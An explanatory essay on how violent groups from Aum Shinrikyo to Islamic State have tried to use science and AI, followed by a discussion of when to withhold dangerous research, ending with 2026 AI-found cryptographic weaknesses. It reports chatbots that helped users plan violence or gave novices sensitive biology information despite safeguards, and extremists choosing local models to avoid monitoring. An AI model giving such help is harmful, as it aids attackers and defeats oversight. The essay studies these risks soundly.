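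## What violent groups have done with science and AI, from Aum Shinrikyo to 2026

Gab needed only a list of beliefs in plain English to give its chatbot a doctrine. A group that wants to kill large numbers of people needs much more, and analysts have few cases to learn from. The best documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack. It was a religious movement with plenty of money, science graduates, and a leader who wanted to bring about the end of the world, which is close to what Joy and Smigrodzki feared.

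### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is the fullest account of the cult's weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these people in detail about biological weapons, because the weapons had not hurt anyone.

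Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could prevent, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they ought to hasten. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

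Aum Shinrikyo spent millions more on weapons, and some of the projects were fantasies. Members discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines. The cult also bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Its chemical and biological programmes were more serious. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In March 1993 Asahara put Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, in charge of chemical weapons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*.

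The biological programme failed. Asahara asked his disciples which poison was the most potent, one of them answered botulinum toxin, and he later ordered them to make it. They produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid. It had no effect on the mice they tested it on, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. In 1990 they sprayed it from trucks anyway, near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the police never noticed the attacks.

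In 1992 and 1993 Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax, but the only strain it is known to have had was a harmless one used in vaccines. Members sprayed it from the roof of one of the cult's buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

The cult's chemists were more successful, and Tsuchiya was making sarin, a nerve agent, by the end of 1993. The cult released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people and injuring hundreds, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. The cult also made small amounts of other poisons and tried to assassinate people with some of them. Most of these attempts failed, but in December 1994 members killed a man in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent.

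### Why the gas worked and the germs did not

Danzig attributed this to the different kinds of skill that chemistry and biology demand. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said at the report's launch, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Scholars of terrorism call this tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Aum's head of biology had trained on viruses and had little experience with bacteria.

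Bleek thinks any one of several problems would probably have been enough to make the biological programme fail. The cult apparently never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, it would have struggled to grow the strain, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their home-made sprayers would have reached few other people.

Two former Aum members said that they knew their anthrax was harmless and planned to make it lethal through genetic engineering. Danzig and colleagues speculate that they had in mind a method that other scientists had recently published. There is no firm evidence that the cult had the materials for it, and Bleek considers the work almost certainly beyond its members. Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough does not fit Aum's biologists at all. It fits Tsuchiya somewhat better, although he also had a degree, a laboratory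 and a great deal of the cult's money.

According to Danzig and colleagues, the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund its weapons programmes, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged the results. That would explain why members sprayed Tokyo with a liquid that hadn't harmed a mouse. The leaders also did the key work themselves. This kept it secret, but Lawfare quotes the study's finding that it severely limited the skills available. The cult had 10,000 members, and at least one of them might well have known how to grow bacteria.

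About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. They had begun by secretly disposing of the body of a follower who drowned by accident, and then killed the follower's best friend, who wanted to leave. By the time Asahara wanted mass murder, they were all implicated in earlier crimes and could hardly leave themselves.

The police were very slow to act, but they still did the programmes a lot of damage. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult's leadership took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the laboratories. Police pressure can also hasten an attack. In March 1995 the cult, expecting a raid within days, attacked the subway with a hurriedly made batch of sarin.

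The think tank CNAS (2011) compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. Aum failed repeatedly and kept going until something worked. Yet even with wealth, trained staff and five years to work, it killed far fewer people than the 2004 Madrid commuter train bombers, who killed about 190 with ordinary explosives. A better-run group with the same resources might have killed many more than Aum did, but it might also have chosen explosives.

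### Al-Qaeda and the predictions that followed

Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, but the same warnings encouraged al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer from Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Leitl worried in 2002 that the mere idea of superhuman AI might inspire the wrong people, and the memo is a real case of warnings about weapons having that effect. Al-Qaeda then recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American science degree, who spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar. Osama bin Laden also met a nuclear scientist who had been dismissed from Pakistan's nuclear programme. The group's research seems to have produced,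 at most, a few chemical devices that might have worked. Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda treated such weapons as one option among several, and it killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001 with hijacked airliners.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The letters contained slogans such as "Death to America", which led many people to blame jihadists. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government. If the FBI was right, the only person known to have killed by mailing anthrax had years of professional training and a secure government laboratory, so limits on what scientists publish would have made no difference to him.

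*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several politicians and scholars predicted in those years that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed long ago without such an attack. The closest case since has been Islamic State's use of crude chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria while it governed cities, but its guns and bombs killed far more people.

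This record is reassuring about small groups up to now. It is a much poorer guide to whether they would still fail with better help, because nearly all of them were held back by a shortage of practical skill.

### What terrorists look for in a technology

Most violent groups never try anything as difficult as what Aum attempted. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed many of its bombs with a cheap Swiss device made to remind drivers when their parking meters would run out. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed in 2007 that terrorists prefer weapons with nine traits whose initials spell "murderous": multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and technology, later made a similar list of ten features, including being cheap, mature, easy to hide and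 easy to adapt.

In May 2026, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin published the most careful sceptical treatment of AI and terrorism. They sort all 19 features into three groups and apply them to generative AI.

| Group | Features that attract terrorists | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reliable, mature, adaptable, useful for several purposes, easy to carry and hide | Faster propaganda and research, but with factual errors, and little evidence of new methods of attack |
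| Availability | Cheap, easy to obtain, simple, safe to use, hard to detect | Free or cheap and easy to use, though less so where few people are online |
| Effect | Destructive, effective, enjoyable | Uncertain, because more propaganda does not mean more recruits |

Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either list against data. The lists explain why attacks with knives and vehicles are common and attacks with biological weapons are rare. They are less useful for explaining Aum, which spent years on weapons that were unreliable, complicated and dangerous to its own members. A cult that wants an apocalypse, the kind of group that most worried the early futurists, may not care much about convenience.

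The article's general finding is that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities. A chatbot can collect information about a target faster than a person with a search engine, but most of that information was already online. It can also produce propaganda in bulk, but everyone else can produce material in bulk too, including governments that want to discourage recruits, and readers have no more attention to give than before. People usually become terrorists through a long process involving friends and personal circumstances, and no study has yet shown how a group could automate it. Glazzard and colleagues think that making chemical, biological or radiological weapons work still takes a great deal of skill.

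They also point to a false alarm from 2009, when President Obama warned that al-Qaeda might attack the United States with "a few key strokes on the computer". Seventeen years later, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

Their argument is strongest on propaganda, where there is plenty of material to study. It is weaker on planning, where they admit that little research exists. A systematic review they cite found 28 suitable studies of AI and terrorism, and only one considered, in passing, how terrorists benefit from easier access to information. So few studies give little basis for concluding that AI does or doesn't help terrorists plan.

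### How extremists have used AI so far

Apart from a few purpose-built chatbots such as Gab's, extremists have mostly used the same AI tools as everyone else. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's 2026 study of Islamic State's online networks, reports that the group's supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, making images, chants and translations. After Islamic State gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader reported the killings. Other supporters argued about whether they were allowed to use technology that unbelievers had built. Supporters blurred the newsreader's face in later videos, apparently because of a religious prohibition on making images of living beings.

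Official guidance came later and was fairly basic. In June 2025 Islamic State's Afghan branch declared in its English-language magazine that learning to use AI was a personal religious duty. The branch soon withdrew that declaration as a mistake, and some researchers think it did so because other jihadists had mocked the ruling. The magazine also printed advice on privacy and a list of permitted uses, including coming up with ideas for a modest-fashion business. A detection tool classified one passage, which urged readers to adopt AI, as entirely machine-written. The articles did not discuss using AI to plan attacks.

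The supporters' chatrooms are more worrying. On the group's main chat server, Broekaert and Clarke found people discussing the use of chatbots for help with explosives, cyberattack code and drones that could carry a payload. They could not tell whether anyone had got anything useful, and most of what they saw was people suggesting ideas to each other. But new tactics in Islamic State have often started with supporters or fighters and been endorsed by the leadership only once they worked, so someone who reads only the magazine will learn of them late.

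Police have also found AI in a number of actual cases:

- In Vienna in April 2025, officers arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter whose ChatGPT logs contained fantasies about attacks and questions about explosives. They found no imminent plot.
- In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, allegedly wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing three girls at school.
- Federal investigators said that the suspects in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, the same month had used an AI chat program to research explosives.
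- In June 2025, police on Long Island arrested a man who had allegedly used AI in making seven home-made explosive devices.

Investigators made similar allegations about the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas that January. It is unclear from these cases whether any of the attacks depended on AI. People have built bombs from printed manuals and websites for decades, and all of these attacks were of familiar kinds. The cases do show that attackers now routinely use chatbots and that the companies' safeguards do not reliably stop them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2026 that eight of ten leading chatbots typically helped users who were planning violence.

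Broekaert and Clarke accept much of the sceptical case. They agree that AI has mostly sped up what the group was already doing, and they found no proof that the uses supporters discuss online have led to attacks. But they find this less reassuring than the sceptics do. Many foiled plots never become public, so the known cases understate the total by an unknown amount. Small gains in efficiency can also add up, as they did with the internet. Terrorists first used it for little more than static websites, and it is now central to their recruiting.

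Broekaert and Clarke describe a common pattern in which a group's first attempts to use a technology go badly, it improves through practice while the product itself gets better, and effective use then rises sharply until the authorities catch up. Their best example is Islamic State's use of small commercial drones, which it adapted without help from any state. Early experts had dismissed the danger because they imagined terrorists trying to copy the Predator, a large American military aircraft that such groups could never have built or kept in the air. A clumsy magazine article and some boastful chatroom messages are roughly what one would expect to see early on if AI follows this pattern, but also if nothing ever comes of it, so they cannot show which is happening.

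The same study gives a counterexample in Islamic State, which became very good at building vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the engineers had been killed. The group had lost the same kind of practical knowledge that Aum's biologists lacked. If AI could preserve such knowledge or teach it quickly, killing or arresting a group's experts would weaken the group less.

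### Open models and the need for secrecy

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro has described a dilemma that every secret organisation faces. Its members have to communicate to plan, but the police can intercept their messages, and staying hidden takes time away from the plot. Islamic State dealt with this partly by having experienced members, whom researchers call virtual planners, coach attackers online. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over much of that work, since a chatbot can give personal advice at any hour without putting another member at risk.

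The dilemma remains with a hosted chatbot because the company can read the conversation. The Vienna arrest gave investigators a long record of what the suspect had asked. Such records help only if somebody acts on them. Broekaert and Clarke write that OpenAI failed to act appropriately on flagged chats by the person who later carried out the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Open-weight models leave no such record if people run them on their own machines. By April 2026, Islamic State supporters on the group's chat server were recommending local models for that reason, though one complained that some models would not answer questions about bombs. Models that run on ordinary computers are weaker than the leading hosted ones, but they may be good enough for a group that doesn't need precision. Analysts suspect that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel has already used open-source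 AI to modify its drones, although Broekaert and Clarke say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

Open models currently attract terrorists more for their privacy than for their capability. This makes the marginal risk of a release harder to judge. A new open model might help a hostile group even if it adds no knowledge beyond what hosted models offer, because the group can ask it questions it would not dare send to a company. But once an adequate open model is available, another of similar ability adds little privacy.

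### Whether AI can replace laboratory training

Aum's history raises the question of whether AI can give an untrained person the practical skill that the cult's biologists never acquired. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments, separately from the misuse tests that developers run on their own models.

In an early study, published in January 2024, the American research institute RAND had teams plan an imaginary biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans, but the chatbots of that time were poor by later standards.

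Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. In one, Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

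In the other study, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out tasks similar to those involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone, and the assessors did not know who had used which. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

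The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

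The two results are consistent. AI greatly improved what novices could work out on paper but made much less difference to their laboratory work, as Danzig's remark about bacteria suggests. In computing, the written code is the finished product, so the large gain on paper is probably a better guide to AI's effect on cyberattacks than the small gain in the laboratory.

The laboratory trial may overstate or understate the danger from a real group. Unlike Aum, its participants had proper equipment and materials and did not need to hide. But they had eight weeks, while Aum had five years and could keep trying after failures. They were also novices, whereas Aum's head of biology was a scientist trained in a related field who could read the literature, run a laboratory and recognise a sensible suggestion. AI might help such a person much more than it helps a beginner, but the trial did not measure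 that.

All of this evidence is older than the strongest models of late 2026. The laboratory trial used mid-2025 models, and the police cases are also from 2025. Broekaert and Clarke searched the chat server up to April 2026, and Glazzard and colleagues published in May. The findings about recruits, secrecy and leaders who ignore bad news depend mostly on people and should change slowly. The small benefit found in the laboratory trial is most likely to be out of date, because it depends on how well a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a beginner's description or a photograph, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Repeating the trial with current models, and with a third group trained in a neighbouring science, would show how much of the difficulty Aum had still remains.

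## When to withhold dangerous results: biology from 2001, cryptography in 2026

Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Spike Jones, a member of the Extropians mailing list, thought of a way for terrorists to destroy what he estimated would be a billion dollars of value for every thousand dollars they spent. He thought the attackers might not have to die. He didn't describe the idea, but asked whether posting it would give terrorists an idea they had missed or help protect people by alerting "the good guys", and whether federal agents would visit him.

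Yudkowsky answered on 27 September that both risks were very small, but he advised Jones not to post the idea. Just to win an argument, Yudkowsky had once posted an easy way for red goo (nanomachines built as weapons) to make fusion bombs. He regretted it, although he doubted that the post had changed anything. He said that if Jones's idea was new, Jones should tell one person, such as a friend in the defence industry, who had a realistic chance of getting it to the right people. However, he thought Jones should post any danger that individuals could guard against themselves, including any they could avoid by fleeing a major city.

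This advice depends on who can act on a warning. If only an airline or a ministry can fix a weakness, telling the public informs attackers without adding defenders. A post to a list of futurists would have protected almost nobody, so even a tiny risk was not worth taking.

### Four decisions in biology

Some scientists faced the same choice about results they could describe exactly. In Canberra, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw had engineered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile, for pest control. The altered virus killed the mice instead, including many vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the fear was that somebody would try something similar with smallpox. They discussed the problem with officials and published their paper in the Journal of Virology in February 2001. Jackson said they wanted to warn people that the technology existed. Other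 virologists soon argued that earlier papers had made the result predictable. If so, skilled attackers learned less from the paper than the newspapers feared, and skilled defenders also learned less than Jackson hoped.

In July 2002, Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in Science that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without using any natural virus. Wimmer called the work a warning. The geneticist Craig Venter called it irresponsible, and several members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal. Polio would make a poor weapon where most people are vaccinated, so the main worry was what the experiment implied for other viruses.

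The authors and journals had made both decisions themselves, and at first the journals tried to keep it that way. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group of scientific journals made a legally non-binding agreement to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to take outside advice on them.

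In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed beforehand, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective. It wanted university biosafety committees to do the first review and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

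The board's first real test was the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2005, Nature published the last part of the virus's genome and Science published a paper on the rebuilt virus. Shortly before publication, the US health secretary asked the board to look at the work. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing, asking only for added text about safety and the benefits to public health. The board's power was modest, since Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

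Writing in The New York Times that month, Kurzweil and Joy called the publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that a virus would be easier to make than an atomic bomb, because it needs no plutonium, and could kill far more people. They wanted governments to agree to share such data only with scientists who had suitable security, and to fund a new Manhattan Project on defences against viruses. Restricting a single genome fitted Kurzweil's earlier idea of fine-grained relinquishment, because it meant giving up very little.

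They were right that the materials were easy to get, but they said little about skill, which Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. Skill becomes more common with time, though, and a published sequence can't be withdrawn. Researchers have since found that the vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice against the 1918 virus, so the data is probably less dangerous now than it looked in 2005.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended censorship for the first time in December 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. The board wanted Science and Nature to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work, and officials to give those details only to researchers who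 needed them. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

At the end of March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, voting for full publication unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised text made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. Officials had also failed to find a lawful and practical way to share the missing details with only some scientists. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent the final paper to Science, but both papers were published in full by the end of June.

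The board had also intervened very late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and by December referees, editors and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The US dual-use rules of 2012, issued while the board was meeting in March, therefore required funding agencies to review risky projects well before anyone wrote a paper.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to any of these four publications. This is somewhat reassuring, but few violent groups have ever had the skill to use the research.

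### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) names several kinds of information hazard, and the biology cases involve more than one. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genome of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, as with the atomic bomb. The 1918 genome is a data hazard, while the poliovirus paper was at least partly an idea hazard.

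Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the best one, and experts who publicly debate their country's worst weakness can shorten that search. In his memo, for example, al-Zawahiri credited his enemies' warnings for al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons.

An editor can remove data from a paper fairly easily, but an idea is harder to remove because it may fit in the title. Arguing over whether to suppress something also draws attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The H5N1 dispute similarly turned two technical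 papers into world news.

He calls the danger of informing an opponent an enemy hazard, and a country's own weapons research can create one. Spies steal the designs or the enemy copies what it sees, and in the next war "we battle our own inventions". A country with a long lead may therefore be safer if it slows down. If leaks increase as the gap widens, faster research may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

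Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Someone with a dangerous result still has to make that judgement, and often several people have the same result.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use an invented case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. Although all the scientists want what is best for the world, the most optimistic one has decided for the rest.

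Suppose that publishing a result would have a true value *V* for the world, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each group that has the result estimates *V* with some random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the error is below *x*. A group wrongly judges a harmful result worth publishing if its error is large enough to make the estimate positive, which happens with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* groups judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

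*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, each group would have to cut its chance of error to about 1 per cent.

The figure is lower if the groups tend to make the same mistakes, as people who read the same journals and ask the same advisers often do. If all ten always agreed, it would be 10 per cent. Either way, a hostile group only has to wait for one well-meaning group to make a mistake.

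Bostrom and colleagues give real examples, though some are ambiguous. In the late 1970s, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Every government that knew the secret had chosen to keep it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He told colleagues after war broke out because he feared a German bomb, and so helped start the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

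Their remedy is a principle of conformity, which asks people in this position to act alone less often. The simplest way to follow it is for everyone with the result to talk to each other, but this can spread the information they are worried about. Someone who can't talk to the others can imagine being the most optimistic of them and demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half of a typical error, or a whole typical error if there are four people.

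A group can also agree to follow a law, a custom or a majority vote, even if some members still disagree with it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar in California could set guidelines. The journals' screening agreement may have helped in the same way. National rules are less useful because scientists in the most permissive country can still publish.

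The main objection to the principle is that much historical progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and other officials with access to them would presumably have voted to stop him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done more harm than good if everyone had always followed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, uses that concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars used to be far too deferential, so the curse may have corrected for that. Modern science, by contrast, already rewards whoever publishes first.

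Ellsberg's leak is a poor precedent for publishing a dangerous method, because he revealed what a government had done and did not give anyone a new way to kill. The case for acting alone is stronger when an institution is hiding its own conduct. Another reason for caution with methods is that publication cannot be undone, while a group that withholds a result can still publish it later.

### When publication helps attackers more

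The curse matters only if publication would do more harm than good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge this for deliberate misuse. It followed the argument over OpenAI's GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security.

Security researchers usually publish the flaws they find in software after giving the maker time to fix them. Attackers could probably have found the flaws anyway, and a patch often takes only weeks to write and reaches users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with fields where publication does less for defenders.

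| Published knowledge | Available defence | How easily the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch that fully removes the flaw | Easily, often through automatic updates |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (2003) | Giving up master keys | Slowly and at great cost, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine for some viruses, none for others such as HIV | Depends on the virus |
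| How to enrich uranium, if published in the 1960s | Almost none against the finished bomb | A centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a shelter |
| How to imitate a person's voice with AI | Detection, or new habits of checking who is calling | Slowly, because people rely on voices every day |

The voice example shows why they thought AI differs from software flaws. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice. That trust is useful, and no update can remove it. AI automates things that normally take human intelligence, so it can stand in for people wherever they deal with one another.

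Automatic detection only partly protects against AI-generated fakes. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once their detector had filtered out the obvious fakes, the rest were harder to catch unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering. A telephone company that wanted to catch fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would flag some real voices as fake.

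Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have found it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a Goldilocks zone. A leading state may be able to make the discovery itself, and an isolated extremist may not understand the paper. Aum Shinrikyo, which had science graduates and a great deal of money, is the kind of group most likely to fall in between. The range depends on what a laboratory releases. A deep insight mostly helps strong research teams that had missed it, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Defenders such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and may already know what a paper contains.

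Shevlane and Dafoe would set aside the argument, often made by researchers, that withholding a result is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make, since otherwise every group can justify publishing by saying that another group would. This is sensible for a field whose members can agree on a rule, but less convincing when the likely rival is a foreign laboratory that would ignore it.

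They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They did not count benefits outside security, such as economic growth, which could still justify publication. Their argument about social habits applies best to AI that imitates people. By 2026, some of the most sensitive results from AI laboratories were mathematical discoveries by models, and these have to be judged more like other flaws in computer systems.

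### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. Cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it, so they normally publish their attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

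Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there was no better time for AI to become good at this work. The internet was moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and public attacks would show which of the candidate systems deserved confidence.

Anthropic took more precautions in November with results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), the company first showed the results privately to several cryptographers. A review group then found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks on the current standards, so it broke nothing in practice.

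Keeping the work quiet even for a few days was hard. According to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted an unsalted hash of the paper's title on 29 November. A hash of this kind is a scrambled version of the text that anyone can use to check a guess. Somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning. Rumours of broken encryption were already spreading, and Knodel wished that people had waited for the facts.

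On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced findings they would not publish. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods, the names of the affected systems and the exact dates of discovery.

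Their decision is close to what Yudkowsky told Jones in 2001. The companies gave officials the details, and they warned the public because organisations everywhere need to change their systems. On Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this is a strong case for withholding the method. A defence exists, as with a software flaw, but it spreads slowly, as with the master keys. Both companies had expected to take several years to move to the new standards themselves, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack before then could expose everyone who had not moved.

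Secrecy has limits even here. The announcement is an idea hazard because skilled mathematicians learn from it that there is something to find. Defenders' actions can also give hints. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common standard for encryption and signatures, though they may have had other reasons. And the new standards can't protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored.

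State agencies with good mathematicians probably gain the most from such hints. A cult could do little with them unless an AI model filled in the mathematics and wrote the program. Capable models make idea hazards worse because they let more people turn an idea into a working attack. The two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

The US government may have wanted the research paused as well as kept secret. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to be continuing. In their statement, they cite cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

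Goldwasser's argument for continuing the research is convincing. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones. If both companies stopped looking, defenders might first learn of the next weakness from an attack. But the argument doesn't require anyone to publish a method, and it implies that withholding one gains only a limited and unknown amount of time. The usefulness of secrecy will depend on how many organisations replace their cryptography before somebody else finds the same method.

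### The redacted evidence on Anthropic's speed

The secrecy is harder to judge in METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

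The company's main safety argument is about enemy hazards. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who said the details would give others a roadmap, also wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing them would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. A cult could do little with advice on how to run a leading laboratory, but a hostile state with its own AI industry could probably use it, and so could any careless competitor.

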